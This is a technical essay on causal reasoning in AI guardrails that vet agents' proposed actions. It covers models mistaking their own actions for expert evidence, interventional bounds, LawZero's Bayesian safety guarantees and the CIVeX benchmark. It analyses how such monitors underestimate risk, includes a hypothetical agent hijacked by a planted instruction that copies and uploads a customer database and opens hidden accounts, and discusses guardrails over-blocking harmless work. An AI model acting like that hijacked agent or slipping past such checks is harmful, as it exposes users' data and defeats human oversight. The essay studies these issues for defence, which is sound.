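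Then the model has to choose a box itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box with probability one half. If it picks box 1 and treats that choice like one of the expert's, it assigns probability one to the prize being in box 1, although the true probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

The backup example shows how the error grows over two steps. Suppose one nightly job copies the data of two servers, so fresh copies exist for both or neither, with equal probability. Operators check the job's status and delete each old backup with probability 0.9 if fresh copies exist and 0.1 if not. An agent is instructed to delete both old backups but cannot check the status. As before, a deletion causes data loss with probability 0.01 if a fresh copy exists and 0.6 if not.

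A model trained on the operators' records puts the probability of fresh copies at 0.9 after the agent's first deletion. After the second it is

0.9 × 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.988.

The estimated risk falls from 0.069 for the first deletion to 0.017 for the second, although the agent has learned nothing and the actual risk is still 0.305.

The correction is to let only observations change the probability of the hidden situation. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two deletions, o₁ what happened after the first, and ∝ "proportional to". The deluded and corrected probabilities are

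P(u | a₁, o₁, a₂) ∝ P(u) P(a₁ | u) P(o₁ | u, a₁) P(a₂ | u)

P(u | do(a₁), o₁, do(a₂)) ∝ P(u) P(o₁ | u, a₁).

The second line drops the factors for the choices and keeps the one for the outcome. For the agent without access to the status, the two lines give these risks of data loss:

| Deletion under review | Read as an operator's choice | Treated as imposed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.069 | 0.305 |
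| Second, result of the first unknown | 0.017 | 0.305 |
| Second, no loss after the first | 0.013 | 0.180 |
| Second, loss after the first | 0.261 | 0.590 |

A successful first deletion is evidence that the nightly job is working, so the corrected risk falls to 0.180, not 0.013.

A model that mistakes its own actions for an expert's can grow more confident in a wrong belief each time it acts, even when the results count against that belief. Ortega and colleagues use a slot machine with five arms, the best of which pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. Suppose the model tries arm 3 and wins nothing. Treating the pull as the expert's multiplies the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by six, while the loss only divides them by three. The probability that arm 3 is best therefore rises from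 0.2 to 0.33, and a second losing pull raises it to 0.5. If the model instead treats its pulls as imposed, so that only the losses count as evidence, the probability falls to 0.08 and then 0.03. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. Two of the three runs that treated pulls as the expert's settled on a wrong arm, while all three that treated them as imposed ended mostly on the best one.

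The correction requires knowing the causal order. If the agent's first action had been to run the copying job, imposing that action should make fresh copies more probable, because the copies come after it.

The same delusion can affect both the agent and the guardrail. An agent built on a language model may treat its own act of deleting data as evidence that a copy exists, and go on to reformat the disk. A guardrail built on a similar model may make the same inference from the transcript and find nothing wrong. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal most of θ. This is another reason to include the job's status in the guardrail's context.

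### Why more demonstrations do not help

More expert records would not remove the delusion. When the model's action differs from the expert's, the rest of that record no longer applies, and another record that begins with the model's action may come from a different hidden situation. Ortega and colleagues propose training the model alongside an expert who knows θ and reveals, at each step, what they would have done. The model then learns to predict the expert's choice after its own actions, which carry no information about θ. For backups, an operator who can see the job's status would follow the agent's runs.

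The other remedy is to train the model on the results of its own actions. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, tested this on a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and five had random settings known only to the experts. After training on the experts' games, the model predicted that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. The gap between its predictions and the true probabilities, measured by KL divergence, was 1.386. Further training on its own games reduced this to 0.177. The model opened the lock only slightly more often (17.1% of games, up from 16.3%), but its predictions of whether it had succeeded were much more accurate.

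A world model does not necessarily give an interventional estimate, even though it takes the current state and a proposed action as separate inputs and predicts the next state. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) argues for such models but accepts that one trained only on passive data may still learn spurious correlations.

### Tests of language models

Developers already train current agents partly on the agents' own outputs, so the delusion may be weaker than the theory suggests. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) provide indirect evidence in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They then rewrote the history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong.

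The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but they also got worse after a faulty one. This fits the account above, since a transcript full of mistakes looks like the work of someone who makes mistakes. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of producing a likely continuation, or that removing earlier reasoning from the history may have weakened the history's influence. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) adds that a counter that goes up by one each turn stays accurate where the running total does not.

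Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, gave six models 1,360 scenarios and counted how often they answered a question about an intervention with a correlation. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 17.3% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 7.7% and GPT-5.2 in 3.7%. Feedback on the outcome alone corrected 24.5% of GPT-5.2's remaining errors, while a critique of the causal reasoning, such as pointing out an unexamined confounder, corrected 77.6%. A guardrail that asks a second model to look for hidden common causes could therefore do better than one that only asks the first model to think again.

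Part of this ability may depend on familiar subject matter. *Caliper* (2026) tested five open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions. When neutral labels replaced the variable names, average accuracy on interventional questions fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, close to guessing. Accuracy on observational questions was near 50% either way. These models are far smaller than the strongest ones, but a guardrail for unusual software would also have to work without familiar names.

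It is unclear whether training on more interventional data would help. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) trained language models on artificial worlds in which two variables were negatively correlated even though one had a positive effect on the other. As the interventional share of the data rose from zero to 100% across six levels, the models' accuracy in judging the sign of the effect was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. This result is a reason for caution about LawZero's design, which relies partly on a minimum share of interventional training.

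*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves that fine-tuning and examples in the prompt give a model only a limited ability to distinguish causal graphs that produce similar observational data. Its proposed method moves part of the work to a separate Bayesian program, which combines an unmodified model's answers to small questions, such as whether one variable changes when someone sets another. The method outperformed fine-tuned models by an average of 24%, and its advantage grew with the complexity of the graph. However, it still needs the model's answers to be right. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if a model's ordinary probabilities are wrong, its answers about interventions are not guaranteed to be correct, even if its causal knowledge is.

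Textbook questions about the do-operator state that someone intervenes, whereas a guardrail's prompt usually contains a transcript and asks what will happen next. A model could therefore answer every textbook question correctly and still interpret the agent's commands as if a well-informed operator had issued them.

### The action as evidence about the agent's aims

Treating every action as imposed would remove the delusion, but it would also discard information about the agent. Suppose that a planted instruction has hijacked the agent in 2% of tasks. Copying the customer database to a temporary folder is harmless in itself, but a hijacked agent does this with probability 0.9 and then uploads the copy to an outsider with probability 0.9. An ordinary agent makes the copy with probability 0.05 and never uploads it.

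In 10,000 tasks, 180 hijacked agents and 490 ordinary ones make the copy, and 162 uploads follow. The probability of harm given that the agent itself decided to copy is therefore 162/670, or about 0.24. If something other than the agent's decision caused the copy, the probability that the agent was hijacked would remain 2%, and the estimate of harm would be 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. A guardrail that used this second estimate with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the copy, even though the copy is its best early warning of an upload.

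This is consistent with Ortega and colleagues, who treat a model's own actions as interventions and data from outside the model as ordinary evidence. The agent's proposals come from outside a separate guardrail, so they count as evidence. The mistake in the backup example was to interpret the proposals using the operators' selection policy instead of the agent's. As with a single action, the guardrail should condition on the proposals and intervene on their execution, but the hidden factors now include the agent's aims as well as the state of the world.

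Records of other people can also make a guardrail too pessimistic about the steps that follow an action. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and anything else loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, so a model trained on their games avoids starting with a diamond. But a player who will certainly pick two more diamonds should start with one. A guardrail could similarly block the first step of a safe repair because most people on record failed to finish the repair.

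The simulator Déletang and colleagues used can rewind a run, change one thing and continue. A designer could use such a tool to check whether uploads are more common when the agent chose to make a copy than when the simulator made the copy for it. If so, the choice is evidence about the agent's aims.

### One action or a whole plan

An agent may submit a plan along with its first step, which raises the question of whether the planned steps are evidence too. Everitt and colleagues extend evidential and causal decision theory to sequences of actions and find two evidential rules but only one causal rule. Let h be the history so far, a the next action and π the whole plan, including a. The rules predict the next event using different probabilities for a hidden state s:

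- the action-evidential rule uses P(s | h, a)
- the policy-evidential rule uses P(s | h, π)
- the causal rule uses P(s | h)

There is no separate causal rule for plans because imposing later actions gives no information about s. Even the causal rule uses past actions as evidence, since they are part of h, and treats an action as imposed only during the decision about that action. The corrected formula of Ortega and colleagues never uses the model's own actions as evidence.

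Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a parasite that infects half of all agents and makes them fond of cats. Infection lowers an agent's utility by 10, and seeing a doctor, who can cure it, lowers utility by 4. Among agents who don't see the doctor, the healthy ones always meet a kitten and the infected ones meet one a fifth of the time. Petting the kitten adds 1 to utility. Infected agents pet it with probability 0.8 and healthy agents with probability 0.2.

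As with the smoking lesion, both evidential rules advise against petting the kitten. Under the action-evidential rule, skipping the doctor is worth −4.3, so the rule recommends paying 4 for the cure. Under the policy-evidential rule, the plan not to pet a kitten is already evidence of health, so skipping the doctor is worth −3.5 and the rule recommends it. The causal rule recommends the doctor because the best plan without one, which includes petting the kitten, is worth −4.4. Planning not to pet kittens does not cure the infection, and agents who adopted that plan whether or not they were infected would lose 5 on average.

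A guardrail can make the policy-evidential mistake with the copied database. Suppose a hijacked agent that has made the copy also opens a hidden login account half the time, whether or not it uploads anything. Given the copy alone, the probability that the agent is hijacked is 0.27, and the risk of a hidden account is 0.13. If the guardrail also conditions on no upload, the probability of a hijack falls to 18/508, or 0.035, and the risk of a hidden account falls to 0.018.

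The lower figure is right if the agent could have uploaded the data and did not, but wrong if the guardrail blocks all uploads, because the absence of an upload is then no evidence of the agent's aims. A promise not to upload is evidence only to the extent that hijacked agents are less likely to make it, and they lose nothing by writing a harmless plan.

Everitt and colleagues exclude plans that the agent would abandon along the way. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Under the policy-evidential rule, the plan to look and then take only that box is worth $990,000, and no other plan is worth more. But an agent that had seen the million would take both boxes, so the plan is excluded. A guardrail should likewise check whether the agent, after completing the dangerous beginning of its plan, would still have reason to carry out the safe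 ending.

### Risk over a whole run

Small risks add up over a run, as they did in the exploding bandit. If each of 100 steps independently adds a 0.1% chance of harm, the probability of harm over the run is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

A guardrail with a threshold of 0.1 for each action would pass every step.

The total risk also depends on whether the steps share a hidden cause. Suppose the average risk per step is 0.1% because 1% of runs carry a 10% risk at every step and the rest carry none. Harm then occurs in only about 1% of runs, because the harmful steps are concentrated in those runs. Independent risks are close to the worst case, since an average of 0.1% per step can never produce a total above 10%, the sum over all steps.

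In LawZero's design, the limit that Bengio and colleagues set for the whole deployment applies to a quantity from Definition 5.15:

max{0, logit P(H | do(guarded policy)) − logit P(H | do(always abstain))}.

P is the exact Bayesian posterior that the predictor approximates. A predictor is "dangerous" if this increase in log-odds exceeds the limit. The do-operator applies to the entire rule for releasing answers, whereas the check on each release changes a single answer and leaves the rule for all others unchanged.

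Checking each release separately therefore does not bound the total increase in risk, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in Remark 5.28. In an extreme case, two answers each contain everything an attacker needs, and harm has probability 0.5 if the system releases at least one of them and 0.01 if it releases neither. When the system checks either answer, it has already released the other or is about to, so withholding the one being checked would not change the probability of harm. The measured increase is zero both times and both answers pass, but the log-odds of harm are 4.6 higher than if the system had released neither.

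The paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how rare such predictors are and how little training favours them. It does not close this gap, because a designer must still check or assume, for each deployment, that even the exact posterior would stay within the limit behind the same guardrail.

A running total of estimated risk is a natural safeguard, since the probability of any harm is at most the sum of the risks of the steps. But the total can underestimate the danger if the individual estimates are too low. Suppose the nightly job covers five servers instead of two, and the agent without access to the job's status deletes all five old backups before anyone learns the results. A model that treats the deletions as if the operators had made them estimates the risks at 0.069, 0.017, 0.011, 0.010 and 0.010, for a total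 of about 0.12, while the actual probability of losing data is 0.52.

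## Can caution make up for not knowing the causal structure?

A cautious guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm that any plausible causal theory gives. This can keep it from underestimating harm because of a wrong theory, but only if the true theory is among those it considers. It may also keep blocking safe actions, because records of past actions may never be enough to correct an estimate that is too high. A designer can reduce this problem by making causal assumptions or running experiments.

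### Theories that fit the same records

Two causal models are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probabilities to everything people can observe without intervening. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains that such models can still predict different results for an intervention.

The two accounts of the backup records are an example. Under the first theory, there is no hidden factor and an imposed deletion carries a 0.069 risk of harm. Under the second, the operators check for a fresh copy and the risk is 0.305. Suppose a guardrail gives the first theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1. Both fit the records equally well, so the weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1 however long the log becomes. The average estimate for an imposed deletion is

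0.9 × 0.069 + 0.1 × 0.305 ≈ 0.093.

With a threshold of 0.1, a guardrail using this average allows the deletion, even though the risk is 0.3 if the second theory is true. A guardrail using the more cautious theory blocks it.

The verdict depends on a prior that the records cannot correct. If the second theory's prior were 0.14 instead of 0.10, the average would be 0.102 and the guardrail would block the deletion. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the general result that, in such problems, even unlimited data only narrow the answer to a region, and the prior determines the probabilities within it.

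The records are also consistent with deletion being harmless. *Causal inference via algebraic geometry* (2015) proves that if only two yes-or-no variables are observed, any model in which one affects the other can be replaced by a model that fits the observations equally well, in which neither affects the other and hidden common causes explain the relationship. In the backup example, operators might happen to delete backups of data that was about to be lost anyway. If no data were lost when operators kept the backup, this theory puts the risk of data loss under an imposed deletion at 0.0345. We can reject the theory only because we know how storage works.

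*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method of learning from passive data avoids this problem. A learner receives the same data whichever of two equivalent models is true. If the models disagree about a share r of the possible interventions, any learner's expected error rate is at least r/2 under one of them. Similarly, the two theories give 0.069 and 0.305 for the backups, so any single estimate must be wrong by at least half the difference, 0.118, under one of them.

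### What remains of the Bayesian bounds

The first of the two Bayesian oracle bounds, Proposition 3.3, fails if we apply it to interventional probabilities here. The product of posterior and harm probability is 0.9 × 0.069 = 0.062 for the first theory and 0.1 × 0.305 = 0.031 for the second, so the guardrail selects the first theory and allows the deletion. More data would not lead the guardrail to select the second theory, even if it is true, because both theories predict the same data.

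Proposition 4.5 does not need the theories to predict different data, only the true theory to stay in the credible set, I^α. The highest harm probability in that set then cannot be lower than the true theory's own. This holds for any number that a theory assigns to an action, and Bengio and colleagues allow the harm probability to be any function of the theory, the context and the data. If every theory is a causal model that defines an interventional probability, then

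P(H | do(a), c, τ*) ≤ max_{τ ∈ I^α} P(H | do(a), c, τ)

at every step with probability at least 1 − δ.

Bengio and colleagues do not state this version, but it follows from their proof if the list includes a theory that has a positive prior and is right about both the records and interventions. As before, α must also be smaller than δ times that prior. If the second backup theory is true and δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.005. Both theories then stay in the set, and the guardrail uses 0.305 and blocks the deletion.

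The necessary α depends on how finely the designer divides the theories. If a hundred versions of the second theory each had a prior of 0.001, α would have to be below 0.00005, which would let theories with almost no support block actions.

The bound may never tighten, however many records the guardrail collects. If the first theory is true, a deletion carries a risk of only 0.069, but the guardrail will keep using 0.305. Bengio and colleagues list such excessive caution as an open problem, because a simple theory can fit an arbitrarily large dataset and still classify harmless actions as harmful. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. But if the mentor also checks for fresh copies, the demonstrations only add records of the same kind, which leave the weights unchanged.

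*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the bounds guarantee nothing if the true theory is missing from the list, and that nobody can confirm it is there without already having an adequate model of the world. The objection is even stronger for interventions. A designer could notice if every theory on the list predicted the data badly. But a list that contained only the first backup theory would fit the operators' records perfectly, so the designer would have no warning before an agent's deletions began to destroy data.

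### Bounds without causal assumptions

The records do limit the interventional estimate to a range. In the backup example, operators deleted in half of all situations, and harm followed in 3.45% of all situations. Nobody knows what deletion would have done in the other half. At one extreme it would never have caused harm there, and at the other it always would have. The range is therefore

P(H, a) ≤ P(H | do(a)) ≤ P(H, a) + 1 − P(a),

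which is 0.0345 to 0.5345. *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) credits these "natural bounds" to work by James Robins in 1989 and Charles Manski in 1990, and notes that they hold whatever the causal structure is. Tian and Pearl show that they cannot be improved without further assumptions or data.

The width of the range is 1 − P(a), so the range is widest for rare actions. If operators took an action in 1% of situations, the range is 0.99 wide. A guardrail that blocks any action whose upper limit exceeds 0.1 can pass only actions that operators took in at least 90% of situations.

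Even this range covers only imposed actions. An agent might propose deletions only when the operators would have kept the backup, and the operators' records don't rule out that every one of those deletions would cause harm.

*A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) defines the best possible bounds as the lowest and highest values among all causal models that match the data and satisfy the stated assumptions. Each new assumption removes models, but it may not remove the ones that matter to a guardrail. For example, assuming that an action never prevents harm raises the lower bound to equal the overall harm rate, as Tian and Pearl show, but leaves the upper bound unchanged. To pass more actions safely, a designer needs assumptions or data about situations in which people chose not to act.

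### Narrowing the range

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to change the verdict. In one version, which goes back to the statistician Zhiqiang Tan, the designer assumes that the odds of deletion in any hidden situation differ from the average odds by at most a factor of Λ. The operators' average odds are 1 to 1. If the odds in some situation are as low as 1 to Λ, each deletion there represents itself and Λ similar situations in which the operators kept the backup. The probability of harm from an imposed deletion is therefore at most

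0.0345 × (1 + Λ).

With Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding and the limit is 0.069. The limit reaches the threshold of 0.1 when Λ is about 1.9. In the example Λ is 9, which gives a limit of 0.345, somewhat above the correct value of 0.305. A designer who suspects that operators look at anything important before deleting it could hardly rule out a Λ of 2, and so should not rely on the 0.069. To judge which values of Λ are plausible, the designer can check how much visible facts, such as how full the disk was, changed the operators' odds of deleting.

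An instrument is a variable that affects the action but has no other connection with harm. Suppose a company gives randomly chosen sites a target for saving storage. Operators at those sites delete every backup that has a fresh copy and 80% of those that have none, while operators elsewhere behave as before. At the sites with a target, operators delete the backup in 90% of all situations, and in 24.5% of all situations they delete it and harm follows. The natural bounds from these sites alone are 0.245 to 0.345. Because the sites were chosen at random, the same range applies to all the company's sites. The lower bound is above the threshold, so the designer can justify blocking imposed deletions without knowing what the hidden factor is.

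*Assumptions and Bounds in the Instrumental Variable Model* (2024) gives the tightest limits for such data, which in this example are the same 0.245 and 0.345. These limits would be wrong if the target also led staff to make fewer fresh copies, because the target would then affect data loss in a second way.

Front-door adjustment is the method behind Pearl's example of smoking, tar and cancer. It uses an intermediate step, m, through which the action has its whole effect:

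P(H | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) Σ_a′ P(H | m, a′) P(a′).

For example, suppose a large computing job can cause data loss only by overloading a server. An overload is much more likely to cause data loss during maintenance, which the guardrail cannot detect, and operators usually avoid starting jobs then. They start a job half the time, and 40% of jobs cause an overload. Data loss follows 5.9% of overloads when a job is running and 45.1% when none is. The conditional estimate for a job is 0.4 × 0.059 = 0.024, but the adjustment gives 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.059 + 0.5 × 0.451) = 0.102.

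The adjustment depends on the overloads that happened without a job, which provide the missing information about maintenance periods. It is valid only if maintenance does not itself affect the load and jobs cause losses only through overloads.

### Predicting the agent in a new environment

An agent's selection policy is also hard to infer from records. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far an observer can predict an AI system's decisions in an environment where nobody has seen it act. They assume that the system chooses whatever has the highest expected utility under an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where it was observed.

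In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and then meets patients whose blood pressure another drug holds at a fixed level. Two internal models fit all the earlier observations. For the new patients, the expected utilities of the first and second treatments are 0.2 and 0.8 under one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the other, so the observer can't predict which treatment the AI will choose. The observations only limit the second treatment's advantage in expected utility to between −0.4 and 0.8.

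The limits are generally tighter if the value imposed in the new environment was already common in the old one, much as the natural bounds are tighter for common actions. Data from several environments can narrow them further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change, and not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision. So even if a guardrail has learned how often an agent proposes deletions in each hidden situation, those frequencies may not apply after the agent moves to another company's systems.

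### Taking the larger of the two estimates

A simple cautious rule is to calculate both the conditional and the interventional estimate and use the larger one. The designer still needs some way to obtain the interventional estimate, or must use the upper end of its range. With a threshold of 0.1, the rule gives these results in the earlier examples:

| Proposed action | Conditional estimate | Interventional estimate | Verdict | Actual risk if it goes ahead |
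|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion by an agent with no extra knowledge | 0.069 | 0.305 | Block | 0.305 |
| Deletion by an agent that checks for a fresh copy | 0.069 | 0.305 | Block | 0.069 |
| Database restart for the operators' usual reasons | 0.196 | 0.039 | Block | 0.196 |
| Database restart on a fixed timetable | 0.196 | 0.039 | Block | 0.039 |
| Server shutdown, with estimates from the agent's own records | 0.247 | 0.039 | Block | 0.247 |
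| Package upload, with estimates from staff who scan packages | 0.001 | 0.045 | Pass | 0.61 |

The rule catches the dangerous deletion that the conditional estimate misses and the dangerous restart that the interventional estimate misses. It is reliable for an agent whose knowledge lies between that of the people in the records and no knowledge. For example, if the agent follows the operators' policy in some proposals and chooses at random in the rest, its risk is a weighted average of the two estimates, so it cannot exceed the larger one.

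The upload lies outside that range, because the agent favours the flawed packages that the staff avoid. Both estimates are far too low, so taking the larger one does not help.

The rule also blocks useful actions. In 10,000 situations, the agent that checks for a fresh copy proposes 5,000 deletions. Blocking them all prevents 345 losses but stops 4,655 harmless deletions. Blocking the shutdown even increases harm, because the rule doesn't account for what happens after a block.

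A designer can also weigh the two possible mistakes against each other. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) uses the ordinary Bayesian calculation for whatever can be learned from the data and considers the worst case only for the part of the prior that the data can never change. One version minimises regret, the loss compared with the best choice under the true theory.

Suppose a threshold of 0.1 means that blocking an action is as bad as a 0.1 probability of harm, and that the possible risks range from L to U. The largest regret is U − 0.1 for passing the action and 0.1 − L for blocking it. To minimize the largest regret, the guardrail should pass the action if the midpoint of the range is below 0.1. The midpoint for the two backup theories is 0.187, so the guardrail still blocks the deletion. But it would pass an action with a range of 0.02 to 0.15, which a guardrail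 using the highest estimate would block.

### Does learning about causes require acting?

LawZero's predictor learns from a fixed dataset and does not choose experiments during training. Critics of such designs argue that a system cannot learn what causes what unless it acts. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bellot and colleagues cite, supports part of this argument. It implies that data without interventions cannot, by themselves, establish what happens under an intervention. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* adds that this limit applies to learning without assumptions, and that ordinary regression has a similar limit. The dispute is therefore about whether a system that does not act can have good enough assumptions, or data from other people's actions.

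Time order is one such assumption. *Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (2025) notes that it can settle the direction of an arrow between two variables, which observation alone cannot. In LawZero's design, Bengio and colleagues exclude causal models in which a cause comes later than its effect. But time order does not solve the backup problem. The fresh copy exists before both the deletion and the loss, so both theories are consistent with time order.

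Written documents are another source of causal knowledge. Suppose a manual tells operators to check for a fresh copy before deleting anything, and such an instruction is nine times as likely to exist if they do check as if they don't. Reading the manual raises the weight of the second backup theory from 0.1 to 0.5, which no amount of logged data could do. The average estimate rises to 0.187, so the guardrail blocks the imposed deletion.

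However, people can be wrong about causes. The LawZero design records only that the manual's author wrote the instruction, so the predictor must then estimate whether the claim behind it is true.

Written knowledge is least useful for new software and unusual situations. *A scalable environment for interactive causal discovery* distinguishes recalling a causal fact from discovering one by experiment, and notes that recall is useless when nobody knows the answer yet. Earlier research summarised in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* found that language models could retrieve memorised causal relations but failed to infer new ones from statistical evidence.

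The strongest reply is that the predictor can learn from actions other people have already taken. The data for LawZero's predictor are supposed to include medical studies and replicated experimental measurements. Accidents can also serve as experiments. Suppose the tool that shows operators whether a fresh copy exists broke for a week, and they made 20 deletions without it. The first theory predicts about 1.4 losses and the second about 6.1. If there were six losses, the weight of the second theory would rise from 0.1 to 0.93. Where past experiments do not fully settle the question, *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) shows how to combine them with ordinary records to calculate the tightest possible bounds for a given causal graph.

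These replies show that a guardrail doesn't have to run its own experiments, but they don't guarantee that the necessary evidence exists. Bengio and colleagues require the LawZero dataset to become, as it grows, as informative about the causal models as all observable facts together. They accept that some models would remain indistinguishable even then, such as one in which an object's mass in kilograms determines its mass in pounds and one in which the reverse is true. The choice between those models makes no practical difference, but the choice between the two backup theories does, and a company with only the operators' log would still be unable to make it.

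### When a small trial is acceptable

A few imposed actions can show which causal theory is right even when a very long log can't. A trial of the backup theories would use a lottery to choose which backups to delete. Each loss would multiply the odds of the second theory by 0.305/0.069, or about 4.4, and each harmless deletion would multiply them by about 0.75. If the first deletion caused a loss, the average estimate would rise from 0.093 to 0.147 and the guardrail would start to block.

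If eleven deletions in a row were harmless, the second theory's weight would fall below 0.005. A cautious guardrail with α just under 0.005 would then drop that theory and start passing deletions. This would be a mistake if the second theory were true, but in that case the chance of eleven harmless deletions in a row would be only about 1.8%.

Such a trial is easiest to justify if the designer can undo the harm. The designer could move the selected backups out of everyone's reach instead of deleting them, wait to see who needs them, and then restore them. If the harm is real but small, the people who might suffer it should agree to the trial, and the designer should set a number of losses at which the trial stops. A trial is unnecessary if someone can look up the hidden factor, as with the fresh copy.

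Trials for severe harms are less acceptable and take longer. To show with 95% confidence that an action's risk of harm is below 0.1, a designer needs 29 runs without harm. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. A designer sets such a low threshold because even one occurrence would be a disaster, so the trial should take place only in a simulation or sandbox. The designer then has to assume that the results also hold in the real environment.

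Khanzadeh and colleagues propose a method that limits the number and cost of experiments. It keeps every causal model that fits the data, runs an experiment only if the remaining models predict different results, and discards the models whose predictions were wrong. It stops when no experiment below a set cost can separate the remaining models. If the true model was among the original ones, all the remaining models then correctly predict the result of every intervention below that cost.

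The researchers tested the method on image classifiers trained on pictures of digits in which the ink colour correlated with the size of the number. After 60,000 examples, the classifiers made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the classifiers disagreed with labels based on its shape 26% of the time. The method needed an average of 13.6 experiments per picture to establish what a classifier was responding to.

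The guarantees could also be wrong when the true model was not on the list. In a test where the classifier bypassed a component that every listed model relied on, some guarantees were wrong with no sign of a problem, although twenty further random experiments exposed 69% of these. The guarantees also don't cover interventions above the cost limit. For example, two theories may agree about every deletion of a spare copy but disagree about deleting the only copy, which no careful designer would test.

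## How well do guardrails that check causal effects perform in tests?

Guardrails that check causal effects have prevented nearly all harmful actions in tests, but there are few such tests and most use synthetic data. *CIVeX* (Rovai, 2026) appears to report the only test from 2025 or 2026 that compares an observational check with a causal one on agents' proposed actions when there is a hidden confounder. Its guardrail, also called CIVeX, was much safer than the observational check when confounding was strong, but did worse when confounding was weak.

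### How CIVeX decides

CIVeX checks tool calls, the commands through which an agent acts on other software. It needs a causal graph, which someone must state in advance, and records of outcomes with and without the action. From these it estimates the action's average effect on utility, Y:

θ = E[Y | do(action)] − E[Y | do(no action)],

where E stands for the average. CIVeX first checks whether the graph makes this effect identifiable, by back-door or front-door adjustment. If so, it calculates a lower confidence bound, a value that the true effect exceeds with 95% confidence. It then gives one of four verdicts:

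- execute, if the effect is identifiable, the lower bound is at least zero and the action's cost is within a set limit
- reject, if the effect is identifiable but the action fails either of the other two conditions
- experiment, if the effect is not identifiable but the action is reversible and its cost is within the limit
- abstain, in all other cases

In Rovai's example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database table to speed up searches. Utility is measured in milliseconds saved. In the graph, query volume and write volume affect both whether people add an index and how much time it saves. Adjusting for both gives an estimated saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85. The cost is 0.05 and the limit is 0.5, so the verdict is to execute.

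If the graph also contained a hidden factor that influenced both adding an index and saving time, the same records would not be enough to estimate the index's effect. CIVeX would recommend an experiment, or abstain if the action was irreversible or too costly. After the experiment, it would repeat the check on the new data. Each approval comes with a certificate that lists the graph, assumptions, estimate and data used, so an auditor can repeat the calculation.

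### What the two propositions guarantee

In Rovai's first proposition, a verifier approves an action whenever recorded outcomes were better with it than without it. The expected rate of harmful executions is then at least the share of proposals that are harmful but look beneficial in the records. This follows almost directly from the rule, since the verifier approves all such proposals.

The second proposition is about CIVeX. If the graph is correct, every kind of case includes both choices and the confidence bound is valid, then

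P(execute and θ < 0) ≤ α,

where α is 0.05 for a 95% bound. CIVeX executes an action only if the lower bound is at least zero. If the true effect is negative, it must then lie below its own lower bound, which happens with probability at most α.

This bound limits the joint probability that CIVeX executes an action and the action is harmful, not the share of executed actions that are harmful. If CIVeX executed 10% of proposals, half of those executions could be harmful without violating the bound. Rovai's abstract and one appendix describe the result as a bound per executed action, but the proof does not establish that.

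### The benchmark

Rovai's benchmark has 1,890 synthetic cases from six kinds of work: database indexes, service restarts, data migrations, caches, log retention and code branches. Each action is beneficial in about half of its cases and harmful in the rest, so a verifier cannot succeed by looking only at the action's name. All the verifiers receive the same records and graph, although some ignore the graph.

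In 1,050 cases, any hidden confounder is moderate. In the other 840 it is strong, and Rovai designed it to make harmful actions look beneficial and beneficial ones look harmful. A rise of one standard deviation in the confounder changes the odds of the action by a factor of about 12 and the outcome by 2.5 points.

A verifier gains the size of the effect for executing a beneficial action or refusing a harmful one. It loses the same amount for executing a harmful action and 0.3 times that amount for refusing a beneficial one. Each execution also costs 0.05. Refusing everything therefore earns a positive score. The table gives harmful executions as a share of all proposals:

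| Verifier | Harmful executions, moderate | Utility, moderate | Harmful executions, strong | Utility, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle that knows the true effect | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without the experiment option | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Policy gate | 0% | 2.90 | 28.3% | −0.27 |
| Observational association with a confidence bound | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |
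| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning step by step | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
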